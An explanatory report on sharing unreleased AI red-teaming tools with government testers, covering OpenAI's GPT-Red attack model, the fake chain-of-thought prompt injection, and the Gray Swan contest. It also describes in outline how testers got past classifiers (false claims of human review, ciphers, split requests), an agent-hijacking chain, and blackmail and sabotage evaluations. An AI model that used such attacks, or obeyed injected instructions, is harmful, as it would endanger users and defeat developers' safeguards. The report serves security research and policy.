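# Sharing unreleased AI red-teaming tools with governments: access and accountability

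## What are red-teaming tools, and which authorities receive them?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find and fix its weaknesses. AI companies red-team their own models, and a few government bodies also red-team AI systems. Much of this work uses red-teaming tools, such as programs that send a model thousands of hostile requests, collections of requests that have worked before, and mock computer networks for a model to break into. Anyone can download some of these tools, but companies keep others in-house and occasionally let a government body use one privately. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it in-depth access to their models, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details", but it did not list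 the tools.

Suppose a school runs a chatbot that should help pupils with their sums but refuse to give them the finished answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. For example, a pupil might get the answers by asking the chatbot to play an absent-minded teacher who reads the answer sheet aloud. A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction placed in material that the model reads. A classmate might add a line in white text to a shared worksheet, telling any AI that opens it to reply only in rhyme, so that the next pupil who uploads the sheet gets rhymes instead of help. A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks or detects misuse. The school might train the chatbot to refuse more firmly, or run a second program, a classifier, that checks every reply and blocks any that contains a finished answer. Teachers would be *red-teaming* the chatbot if they spent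 an afternoon before term posing as pupils and trying to get the answers out of it.

The New York Times reported in The Indian Express that four experts at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually provided the instructions. The institute's red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

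Testers often sum up such work as an *attack success rate*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines as the proportion of tests that the AI system failed. The figure depends heavily on what counts as one test. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and the attack works exactly once in 25 of the scenarios and never in the other 25. The success rate is then 2.5% per attempt (25 of 1,000) but 50% per scenario (25 of 50), and a developer could correctly publish either figure.

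Every tool also has a *threat model* built into it, an assumption about who attacks, by what route and with what result. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears that someone will persuade an employee to open the vault. A team with only lockpicks learns nothing about whether employees can be persuaded. Similarly, a government body that borrows a company's tool also adopts the company's assumptions about what to worry about, so a clean result is no evidence about dangers the company never considered.

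### Six kinds of tool

What a developer could share falls into six kinds, and a leak would do different damage in each case.

An *attack model* is an AI model trained to find inputs that make other models fail. OpenAI's unreleased GPT-Red is one example. An attack model can produce an attack and then vary it based on the target's reply, roughly as a human red-teamer does, but faster and without tiring. Anyone who obtained a leaked attack model could keep producing new attacks after developers had fixed the old ones, possibly against other companies' systems too.

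*Attack datasets* are collections of inputs that have worked before or that testers expect to work. The inputs are fixed, so a leaked dataset becomes less dangerous as developers fix the vulnerabilities it exploits. A leak also spoils the dataset as a test, because a developer can train its model to refuse those inputs and do well on the test, perhaps without making the model any better at resisting other attacks.

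*Test suites with hazardous content* measure whether a model has knowledge that would help somebody do serious harm. The company Scale recently built one, a benchmark called DualChem, through a partnership with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Marking a suite of this kind requires an answer key, and an answer key to questions about chemical weapons is itself a dangerous document.

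In a *test environment*, the model acts instead of answering questions. One of UK AISI's cyber tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the New York Times reports would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Outsiders would learn comparatively little from a leaked mock network, unless it copied a real one. The leak would mainly harm the testers, because a model trained on the environment could succeed from memory, or recognise the test and behave differently. UK AISI is studying whether models do the latter.

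A *reduced-refusal model* is a version of a model with some or all of its refusals removed. It lets testers measure what the model can do separately from how hard its safeguards are to get past. Without it, a tester who fails to get dangerous help cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing. If the model is highly capable, this is probably the worst of the six tools to leak, because the others help an attacker get past safeguards, while here the refusals have already been removed.

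*Safeguard prototypes and internal monitors* are defences, such as a classifier that is not yet in service or a program that watches how people and models behave on the company's systems. A developer shares them so that testers can look for gaps. An attacker with a stolen copy could search it privately, with no time limit, and find a method that works on the copy before trying it on the real system. The "safeguard details" that UK AISI received belong at least partly in this category, although such details need not include a working copy.

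### Public tools

Plenty of red-teaming software is free to download. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools, of which 18 could test a model directly and 5 could only assist testers, for instance by generating prompts. Among the well-known public tools, NVIDIA's garak is a ready-made test that sends a fixed set of inputs and can process a great many of them at once. CSET describes it as a tool for prompt injection, a term it uses broadly enough to include oddly formatted requests that a user types in. Microsoft's PyRIT can set one AI system to attack another, so the basic idea behind an attack model is already public. UK AISI's Inspect is a harness, or framework for running tests, and red teams must supply their own test data and write their own code for custom tests.

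Inspect is the most instructive of the three because it shows that the dangerous part of a tool can often be separated from the rest. UK AISI can safely make the harness public, since it contains no hazardous questions until someone adds them. The New York Times reported that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. So a developer that withholds a tool has made a choice, and one can reasonably ask which parts needed to be withheld.

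More than half of the public tools in CSET's survey used an AI system to judge whether an attack had succeeded. AI judges make mistakes, but CSET found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the scores were, and it saw no tool with explicit provision for human scoring. An authority should look for the same weakness in private tools. Anyone who doubts a public tool's scores can rerun the test and read the replies, but only the developer and those it gives access to can do this with an unreleased tool.

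### Tools, models and findings

People use the word "access" loosely for three different acts. The first is *sharing a tool*, in which a developer lets an authority use its testing tool. If the tool is not public, this is a *hand-over*, whether the authority receives a copy or has only *hosted access*, which means using the tool remotely while it stays on the developer's computers. The second is *giving access to a model*, in which a developer lets an authority examine the model being tested. This is *pre-deployment access* if it happens before the model's public release. The third is *reporting findings*, in which either side passes on what somebody learned without providing the model or the tool.

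Anthropic's Mythos involved the last two. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not make it public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times account does not mention a tool being handed over. Authorities also share findings privately with developers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a question in Parliament, Narayan (2026) stated that UK AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models.

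An authority's dependence on the developer varies with what it receives. With access to a model, it can run its own tests and draw its own conclusions. With a tool, it can attack any model it can reach, but with the developer's methods. With findings alone, it has to trust the developer's account. A reduced-refusal model is both a model and a piece of testing equipment, but it counts as a tool here because the special version exists for testing or for vetted users. UK AISI's statement lists the non-public tooling as part of "model access", so a count of hand-overs based on official announcements will probably miss some.

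### The receiving bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

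CAISI has a small budget and staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put its funding for the 2026 budget year at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that is spread over two years. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million, while the think tank estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do its whole job. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would make CAISI an office of a few dozen people. CAISI has no regulatory powers, and AI companies have no legal duty to listen to it.

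The centre is also in some disarray. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer dates the halt in publication to June, but it may not have been complete or immediate, since NIST's website carries a notice of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month.

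UK AISI has a similar task to the American centre, CAISI, and much more money. The AI Security Institute describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which includes testing leading systems before and after release. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the name changed from "Safety" to "Security" because of the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100, so one of these counts is imprecise or out of date. Press estimates put its budget at between six and eight times CAISI's, and they vary mostly because some reporters count CAISI's loan and others do not. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according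 to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but that sum cannot be compared with the yearly figure without knowing how many years it covers.

Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that, according to a minister, UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's two directors, still listed it under the science department. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models.

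An authority's budget and staff affect how useful a shared tool is to it. A harness needs people to write code for it and to read the logs to check whether a high score means anything. A finished attack model could save a small office months of work, but that office would also be the least able to judge whether the model was any good.

The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers over AI models. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission, it can evaluate models, request information and measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. Its staff numbers are better documented than its budget. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a parliamentary reply in which the Commission's vice-president for technology said the office had more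 than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. The office's total staff is a poor guide to how many people could run an attack tool, because it includes lawyers, economists and units that promote the use of AI.

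Less is public about security and intelligence agencies than about other recipients. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ, its British counterpart, also work on cybersecurity, but neither regulates AI companies, and there seem to be no public figures for what they spend on testing AI models. They are nonetheless close to the civilian testers. CAISI's mandate includes joint evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. Their role is growing in Washington. Budd (2026) points out in *CAISI Letter*, a senator's letter to two White House officials, that a presidential order of 2 June on advanced AI gives instructions to the heads of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian agency that protects critical infrastructure. AP reported that the president had since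 put his National Intelligence Director in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". But what one agency receives does not necessarily reach the others. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after it came out.

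## Why do developers keep some red-teaming tools unreleased?

Developers withhold red-teaming tools mainly because criminals could also use them to find weaknesses. The best documented case is GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and does not plan to release. Most of the public detail about it comes from OpenAI's short post *GPT‑Red* (2026) and the company's technical paper of the same name by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026).

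OpenAI built GPT-Red because human red-teamers work too slowly to find enough useful attacks to train a model on. A model trained on a small set of attacks learns to recognise them, but attackers can still get through by varying them enough. OpenAI wanted a system that would keep producing new attacks, mostly prompt injections.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders, all of them AI models, practise against each other and improve together. Each round starts with a job that an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or editing files) might do for a user. The training system picks one place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to leak simulated private data. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender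 and revises it based on the result. When the attacker submits a final version, the system checks that it follows the rules, inserts it, and lets the defender continue the job.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack works. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing, because otherwise the easiest way to win would be to edit something no real outsider could reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and also finishing the user's job. In the school example, the classmate could write on the worksheet but not in the school's instructions to the chatbot. The chatbot would score only if it ignored the line about rhyming and still helped with the sums, because if resistance alone counted, it could win every round by refusing to open worksheets.

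After each round, training nudges the attacker and defender towards whatever scored well. Wallace and colleagues describe a cycle in which the attacker finds an approach that works, the defender learns to resist it, and the attacker has to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a single narrow type of attack. With many defenders, it did better by probing each for its own weaknesses. In a trial against nine models, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others.

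OpenAI trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. The training used about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its type. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had done this for earlier models, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper and since GPT-5.3 according to the post.

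### What OpenAI's tests found

All the results in this part are OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The human figure comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers, UK AISI and CAISI. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write its own.

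The 13% is probably an average over human attacks, not the share of scenarios that the human testers broke between them. In the original contest, at least one human attack succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and no other model had a lower share. GPT-5.1 joined halfway through, and OpenAI's copy of the contest may use a different selection of scenarios, but the gap between 13% and 35% is large enough to suggest an average. If so, GPT-Red did much better than a typical human attack, which is a weaker result than outperforming the combined attacks of hundreds of people.

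Part of GPT-Red's advantage also comes from practice on the target. Wallace and colleagues gave the same task to an ordinary GPT-5.5, which did about as well as the humans with a single try and much better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red did better still, so the special training helped, but much of the gain was available without it. The researchers caution that GPT-Red is not better than humans at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

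OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red was given a description of the machine and practised on a close simulation before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and put it on sale for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is good evidence that its attacks can work outside the training environment, although the test covered only one machine and few attackers would have an accurate simulation to practise on.

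In a further test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios not used in the training. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

The results for GPT-5.6, which trained against GPT-Red, depend heavily on which attacks are used. OpenAI separates *direct* prompt injections, which a user types in to override the instructions of whoever set up the chatbot, from *indirect* ones, which are contained in material the model reads. OpenAI's most quoted figure, 0.05%, covers only direct injections. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, based on interviews with the researchers, gives a much worse figure for some of the strongest attacks.

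| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that worked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the contest | None, after OpenAI discounted one as misgraded | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% (over 90% on GPT-5) | MIT Technology Review |
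| Indirect injections held back from training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set | Wallace and colleagues |

The last row is the most informative because it covers attacks that GPT-5.6 had not seen, and a model that has trained against a tool has an advantage when it faces that tool again. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a batch of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept back one dataset from each area of use and left one whole area, coding by agents, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these sets, and 89% in the best case. This is real progress on hard attacks, but it is far below 99.95%. The failure rates look worse than they are because some of the grading is unreliable, so no model could score perfectly on every test, and because the contest rerun left out the extra protections that surround a model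 in a real product.

GPT-Red is not good at attacks that take several turns of conversation, though MIT Technology Review notes that a human attacker would have little trouble with them. It is also not yet strong at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues report that it had less training on both of these and on jailbreaks. A model that withstands GPT-Red could therefore still fail against a person who works up to a request over ten messages.

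### The case for keeping GPT-Red private

Press accounts of the decision are more dramatic than OpenAI's own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, wrote that the company considers the tool too dangerous to let anyone else near it. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also gives the risk of misuse as the reason. In its post, OpenAI wrote only that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot get the malicious capabilities it trained into the tool. That is a good reason to keep GPT-Red out of ChatGPT, but it does not by itself rule out private use by a vetted tester or a government body.

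Releasing GPT-Red publicly would mostly harm people who don't use OpenAI's newest models, which would be fairly well protected because they trained against it. When OpenAI replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on models that had not been part of its training, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the older ones. Other companies' models are probably exposed too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on every other model, where between 44% and 81% of them worked. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. GPT-Red practised on OpenAI's most resistant models, so many of its attacks would probably carry over to other models. In the trial against nine defenders, some of the attacks GPT-Red had tailored to particular models did not carry over, but anyone who had the tool itself could run it against a new target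 and let it start again.

OpenAI also claims that few could copy GPT-Red. The researchers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on it for more than a year with the computing resources of a very rich company, and Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, said that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". OpenAI does not give this as its reason for secrecy, but the case for secrecy depends on it, because withholding the tool would protect almost nobody if criminals could quickly build their own.

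The claim that releasing a tool would give attackers abilities they lack is probably right for one as strong as GPT-Red, but much weaker for tools that are merely good. OpenAI published the training loop, the reward system and several sample attacks, so a rich competitor or a government has most of the recipe and lacks mainly the computing power and training environments. Gray Swan has its own trained attacker, Shade, which Dziemian and colleagues report has already been used to evaluate leading models. An ordinary GPT-5.5, given the chance to practise, also did much better than the human average.

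OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* presented an earlier method for getting an AI system to generate attacks that are both varied and successful. So the company treats the idea of an automated attacker as safe to share, but not the finished attacker. UK AISI makes the same distinction when it gives away its testing harness without the hazardous questions.

### An attack that outsiders found too

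One example shows how long a particular attack can stay secret. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, who named it the "fake chain of thought". Many models write working notes before they answer, and this attack presents an outsider's text as the model's own notes. OpenAI reports that such attacks worked up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6.

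After MIT Technology Review published its article, researchers unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. Their attack was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in a small model that anyone can download. The contest drew more than 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the German research centre MCML. Fellow prize-winner ndurner later described the idea publicly in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* and named the entry as a personal favourite. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried a related approach on the same model.

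The winning pair, with a co-author at MIT, then published the attack and their code in March 2026, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested the attack on six OpenAI models that almost always resisted standard jailbreaks, and it worked in 60% of cases on average. Two of the three authors had no institutional backing or company computing budget.

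Participants in the Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025, had also used the fake chain of thought. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% over nearly 14,000 uses.

OpenAI told the magazine that GPT-Red had found its version of the attack before the outside researchers first wrote about theirs, and it added a note to its paper acknowledging their work. Outsiders cannot check which came first, but the order matters little here. Even if OpenAI was first, its lead was probably only months. During that time, a developer that knew of the attack could train its models against it, while developers that did not know remained exposed to anyone who found it. OpenAI reports disclosing the flaws in the vending machine, but it mentions no similar warning to other developers about the new type of attack.

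Secrecy may still be useful, because GPT-Red may have produced attacks that nobody outside OpenAI has thought of. We only hear about the ones that somebody else has also found, so outsiders can't count the rest. Ye and Cui found one very good idea, but they did not build an attack model. The episode is therefore strong evidence against relying on secrecy to protect a list of known attacks, but only weak evidence against keeping an attack model secret.

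Ye and colleagues also argue that current models resist prompt injections mostly by memorising what past attacks looked like, and that models remain poor at telling where a piece of text really came from. If this is right, the supply of attacks is unlikely to run out soon, each new phrasing needs its own fix, and a leaked attack model would stay dangerous for years. GPT-5.6 may then have memorised a very large number of attacks without becoming much better at recognising an unfamiliar one. Its performance on the held-back attacks suggests that it learned something more general, although up to half of the attacks in the hardest set still worked.

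### The case for release

Other developers need a tool like GPT-Red. All 13 models in the Gray Swan contest proved vulnerable, with attack success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If OpenAI is right that few could copy GPT-Red, the need is even greater, because the difficulty that stops criminals from building such a tool to attack with also stops small developers from building one to train against.

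This is a better argument for sharing GPT-Red's services than for publishing its weights. In the vending machine example, OpenAI ran the attack and disclosed the flaws, and it reports that tests of new safeguards are under way. The machine's operators could benefit without having the tool. OpenAI could do the same for other companies, though this would take some time and be somewhat awkward when the company is a competitor. Developers that want to train a model against a live attacker from the start would need more than a list of flaws at the end, since GPT-5.6 became robust through a great many attacks during training.

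The other argument for release is that outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Nobody without access to GPT-Red can rerun the 84% test, find out exactly what the 13% counts, or examine the attacks that OpenAI held back from training. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that the results "look very promising", but she was judging figures that OpenAI had produced. OpenAI has an incentive to report good results because it sells GPT-5.6 and uses the tests to support its claim that the model is its most robust. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cheated, and its paper reports several unfavorable results. Still, buyers who want to know how safe an agent is with their company's email should not have to rely on the seller's own tests.

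Even if the tool stays unreleased, a single competent outsider with access to it could check the numbers and report on them. OpenAI could also publish a sample of old attacks that no longer work on current models. The sample would help criminals somewhat, because many products still run on old models, but the harm would shrink each year as those products disappeared.

The case against publishing GPT-Red's weights looks strong. OpenAI could not recall them, and attackers who don't need to retrain the model would be among those best able to use them quickly. The case for denying access to everyone outside OpenAI is much weaker, and the company's published reasons barely address it.

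### Other tools that stay private

The attacks from the Gray Swan contest are also a withheld dataset, but the organisers gave different groups different levels of access. Dziemian and colleagues put the test scenarios and scoring software online without the attacks. They also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and had failed on every closed commercial model. Each developer in the partnership received the complete data on attacks against its own models and against models with public weights, so no company got a set of working attacks on a competitor's product. Only UK AISI and CAISI received the full collection. Anyone else can request an evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks and receive a score, but not the attacks themselves.

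The authors describe the most widely effective attacks only in outline, which they say is to prevent misuse. They also complain that fixed security benchmarks go out of date quickly. Publishing the attacks would make that happen sooner, but they do not give this as a reason for withholding the data.

Wallace and colleagues briefly mention another unreleased tool, an internal "helpful-only" model that served as the attacker in some of their experiments. "Helpful-only" is OpenAI's term for what this report calls a reduced-refusal model. They do not explain why it stays internal, but an obvious reason is that it would help criminals just as readily.

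OpenAI limits access to a different product instead of withholding it entirely. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a post from November 2026, introduced a model that finds exploitable weaknesses in software and helps to fix them. The company offers it to "trusted defenders", who apply through a programme called Daybreak. GPT-6 Cyber attacks ordinary software, while GPT-Red attacks AI models, but the problem is similar because defenders and criminals want the same skill. OpenAI evidently thinks that vetting users and watching for misuse make the risk of offering GPT-6 Cyber acceptable.

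The risk of misuse alone therefore does not explain why GPT-Red has no equivalent programme. GPT-Red may be more dangerous, or harder to supervise when somebody else is using it. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason, because the most eager applicants would be other AI developers and OpenAI can advertise resistance to prompt injection. Neither OpenAI's post nor its paper gives a commercial reason, so this is a guess, but anyone negotiating access to such a tool with a developer should keep it in mind.

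## What has actually been shared with governments?

AI developers have let government testers use non-public systems several times since 2025. The best-documented examples are prototype defences and models with refusals removed. There seems to be no public record of a developer giving a government an attack model such as GPT-Red.

Most of the detail about what was shared comes from two company posts of 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both governments confirmed the work only briefly. NIST wrote that CAISI had worked with the two companies to identify security issues in their systems, and both NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. We can therefore be fairly sure that the work took place, but less sure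 of the details, because the companies wanted to present it as a success.

### Defences and unprotected models

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work on a range of harmful requests. Anthropic gave both UK AISI and CAISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to spot and block jailbreaks. Both tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models.

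| | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Non-public prototypes of safeguards | Early versions of the classifiers, then newer ones |
| Models | "Helpful-only" versions with certain guardrails removed | Versions ranging from no protection to full protection, and "helpful-only" versions |
| Signals from the defences | The working notes of the models that monitor for misuse | The classifiers' scores |
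| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content policies |
| Special conditions | Some protections switched off, no account bans | None described |

The signals from the defences probably saved the testers a lot of time. In the school example, a pupil whose trick fails sees only a refusal. A teacher who could also see the classifier's score would know which wording had nearly got through and could work on that one. OpenAI let UK AISI read the monitor's reasoning, which was better than a score because it showed what had triggered the monitor.

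Anthropic reports that unprotected models let testers develop an attack without any defences in place, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also made it easier to score how harmful an answer was. OpenAI suspended account bans, which would otherwise have repeatedly cut off the testers' access.

OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes as OpenAI strengthened them. Some reports identified gaps in OpenAI's product setup that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Others led the company to retrain its classifiers or fix how it enforced its policies.

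The testers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched the first weakness and trained its systems to recognise the disguises. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones working.

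Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so these flaws were probably real. It is harder to judge how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered them substantially stronger by the end, when anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned them. However, neither company published attack success rates from before and after. OpenAI says its other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, but gives no figure for UK AISI's. As OpenAI points out, the number of flaws is also a poor guide to the danger from ordinary criminals, who would not have had the monitor's notes or an exemption from bans.

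UK AISI said it received "non-public tooling", but this need not mean that anyone handed over attack software, since OpenAI's only example of a non-public tool is the monitor's working notes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists "bespoke tooling" among the things OpenAI provided, but OpenAI wrote of "bespoke work", meaning its staff's effort to customise and secure the access. CyberScoop also reported that the companies shared training data. Neither company mentions this, and it fits badly with The New York Times's report that UK AISI's researchers are not told how leading models are trained.

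Both companies describe the work as voluntary but have published few of its terms. Neither says whether the testers received copies or only had hosted access, how long they could keep what they received, or what they could publish. Anthropic also does not distinguish what it gave CAISI from what it gave UK AISI.

UK AISI continued to receive special access to OpenAI's models in 2026. OpenAI reported that the institute had tested its models with the classifiers for cyber misuse switched off, to measure what the models could do without them. Retesting seems to have gone less well than in 2025. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked and had to take OpenAI's word that the jailbreak had been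 fixed.

### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-known finding came from a different arrangement, in which OpenAI provided a product to attack. OpenAI does not mention providing any testing tool. CAISI's team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July 2025.

The testers found two conventional software flaws. At first they thought the product's other protections would make both flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop attributes this belief to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) They then got past the protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a prompt injection that makes an agent follow an attacker's orders. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on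 websites where the user had logged in.

The full attack chain worked about half the time. OpenAI does not say how many attempts that figure is based on, but the rate is high enough for an attacker who can try again. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

This is the clearest success on record, and CAISI achieved it with its own methods, which included using ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. So a small office can find serious problems without borrowing a developer's attack software, at least if it employs people who understand both AI and conventional hacking. A tool like GPT-Red might have found the hijacking step faster, since it is best at prompt injection, but it would probably have been less help with the two software flaws. OpenAI also chose to publicise this case, and it would have had less reason to publicise a month of testing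 that found nothing.

### Testing tools and shared datasets

Anthropic reports that UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding bad behaviour in AI models, to build some of the evaluations that UK AISI ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the closest thing to a documented hand-over of a developer's own testing tool. In Petri, an auditor model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. A researcher might use it to find out whether a model resorts to blackmail, for example.

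Anthropic then released Petri publicly. This case is therefore weak evidence about sharing tools that a developer means to keep private, because a leak could at worst have spoiled the launch. It does show that a government body can put a developer's tool to practical use and keep using it. Anthropic later wrote that UK AISI had made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. UK AISI also built its own evaluations with Petri instead of running a fixed set from Anthropic, which probably made it less dependent on Anthropic's ideas about what to look for.

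The full collection of attacks from the Gray Swan contest was more sensitive. It included working attacks on several companies' products and went only to UK AISI and CAISI. But both institutes had helped run the contest, so this was closer to partners sharing results than to a developer giving a government access to its tools.

In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft gave the most detail about what it would contribute. It said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it and NIST would develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing how AI systems behave under attack, drawing on research and tools from Microsoft's own AI red team. CAISI may receive some of those tools, but Microsoft could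 equally mean that its staff will bring what they have learned.

Unlike a loan, joint development lets the authority shape the threat model from the start. But Microsoft will know what is in the dataset, so CAISI would need to keep some questions to itself if it wanted to use the dataset to test Microsoft's products. Microsoft was announcing a plan, so there were no results to judge.

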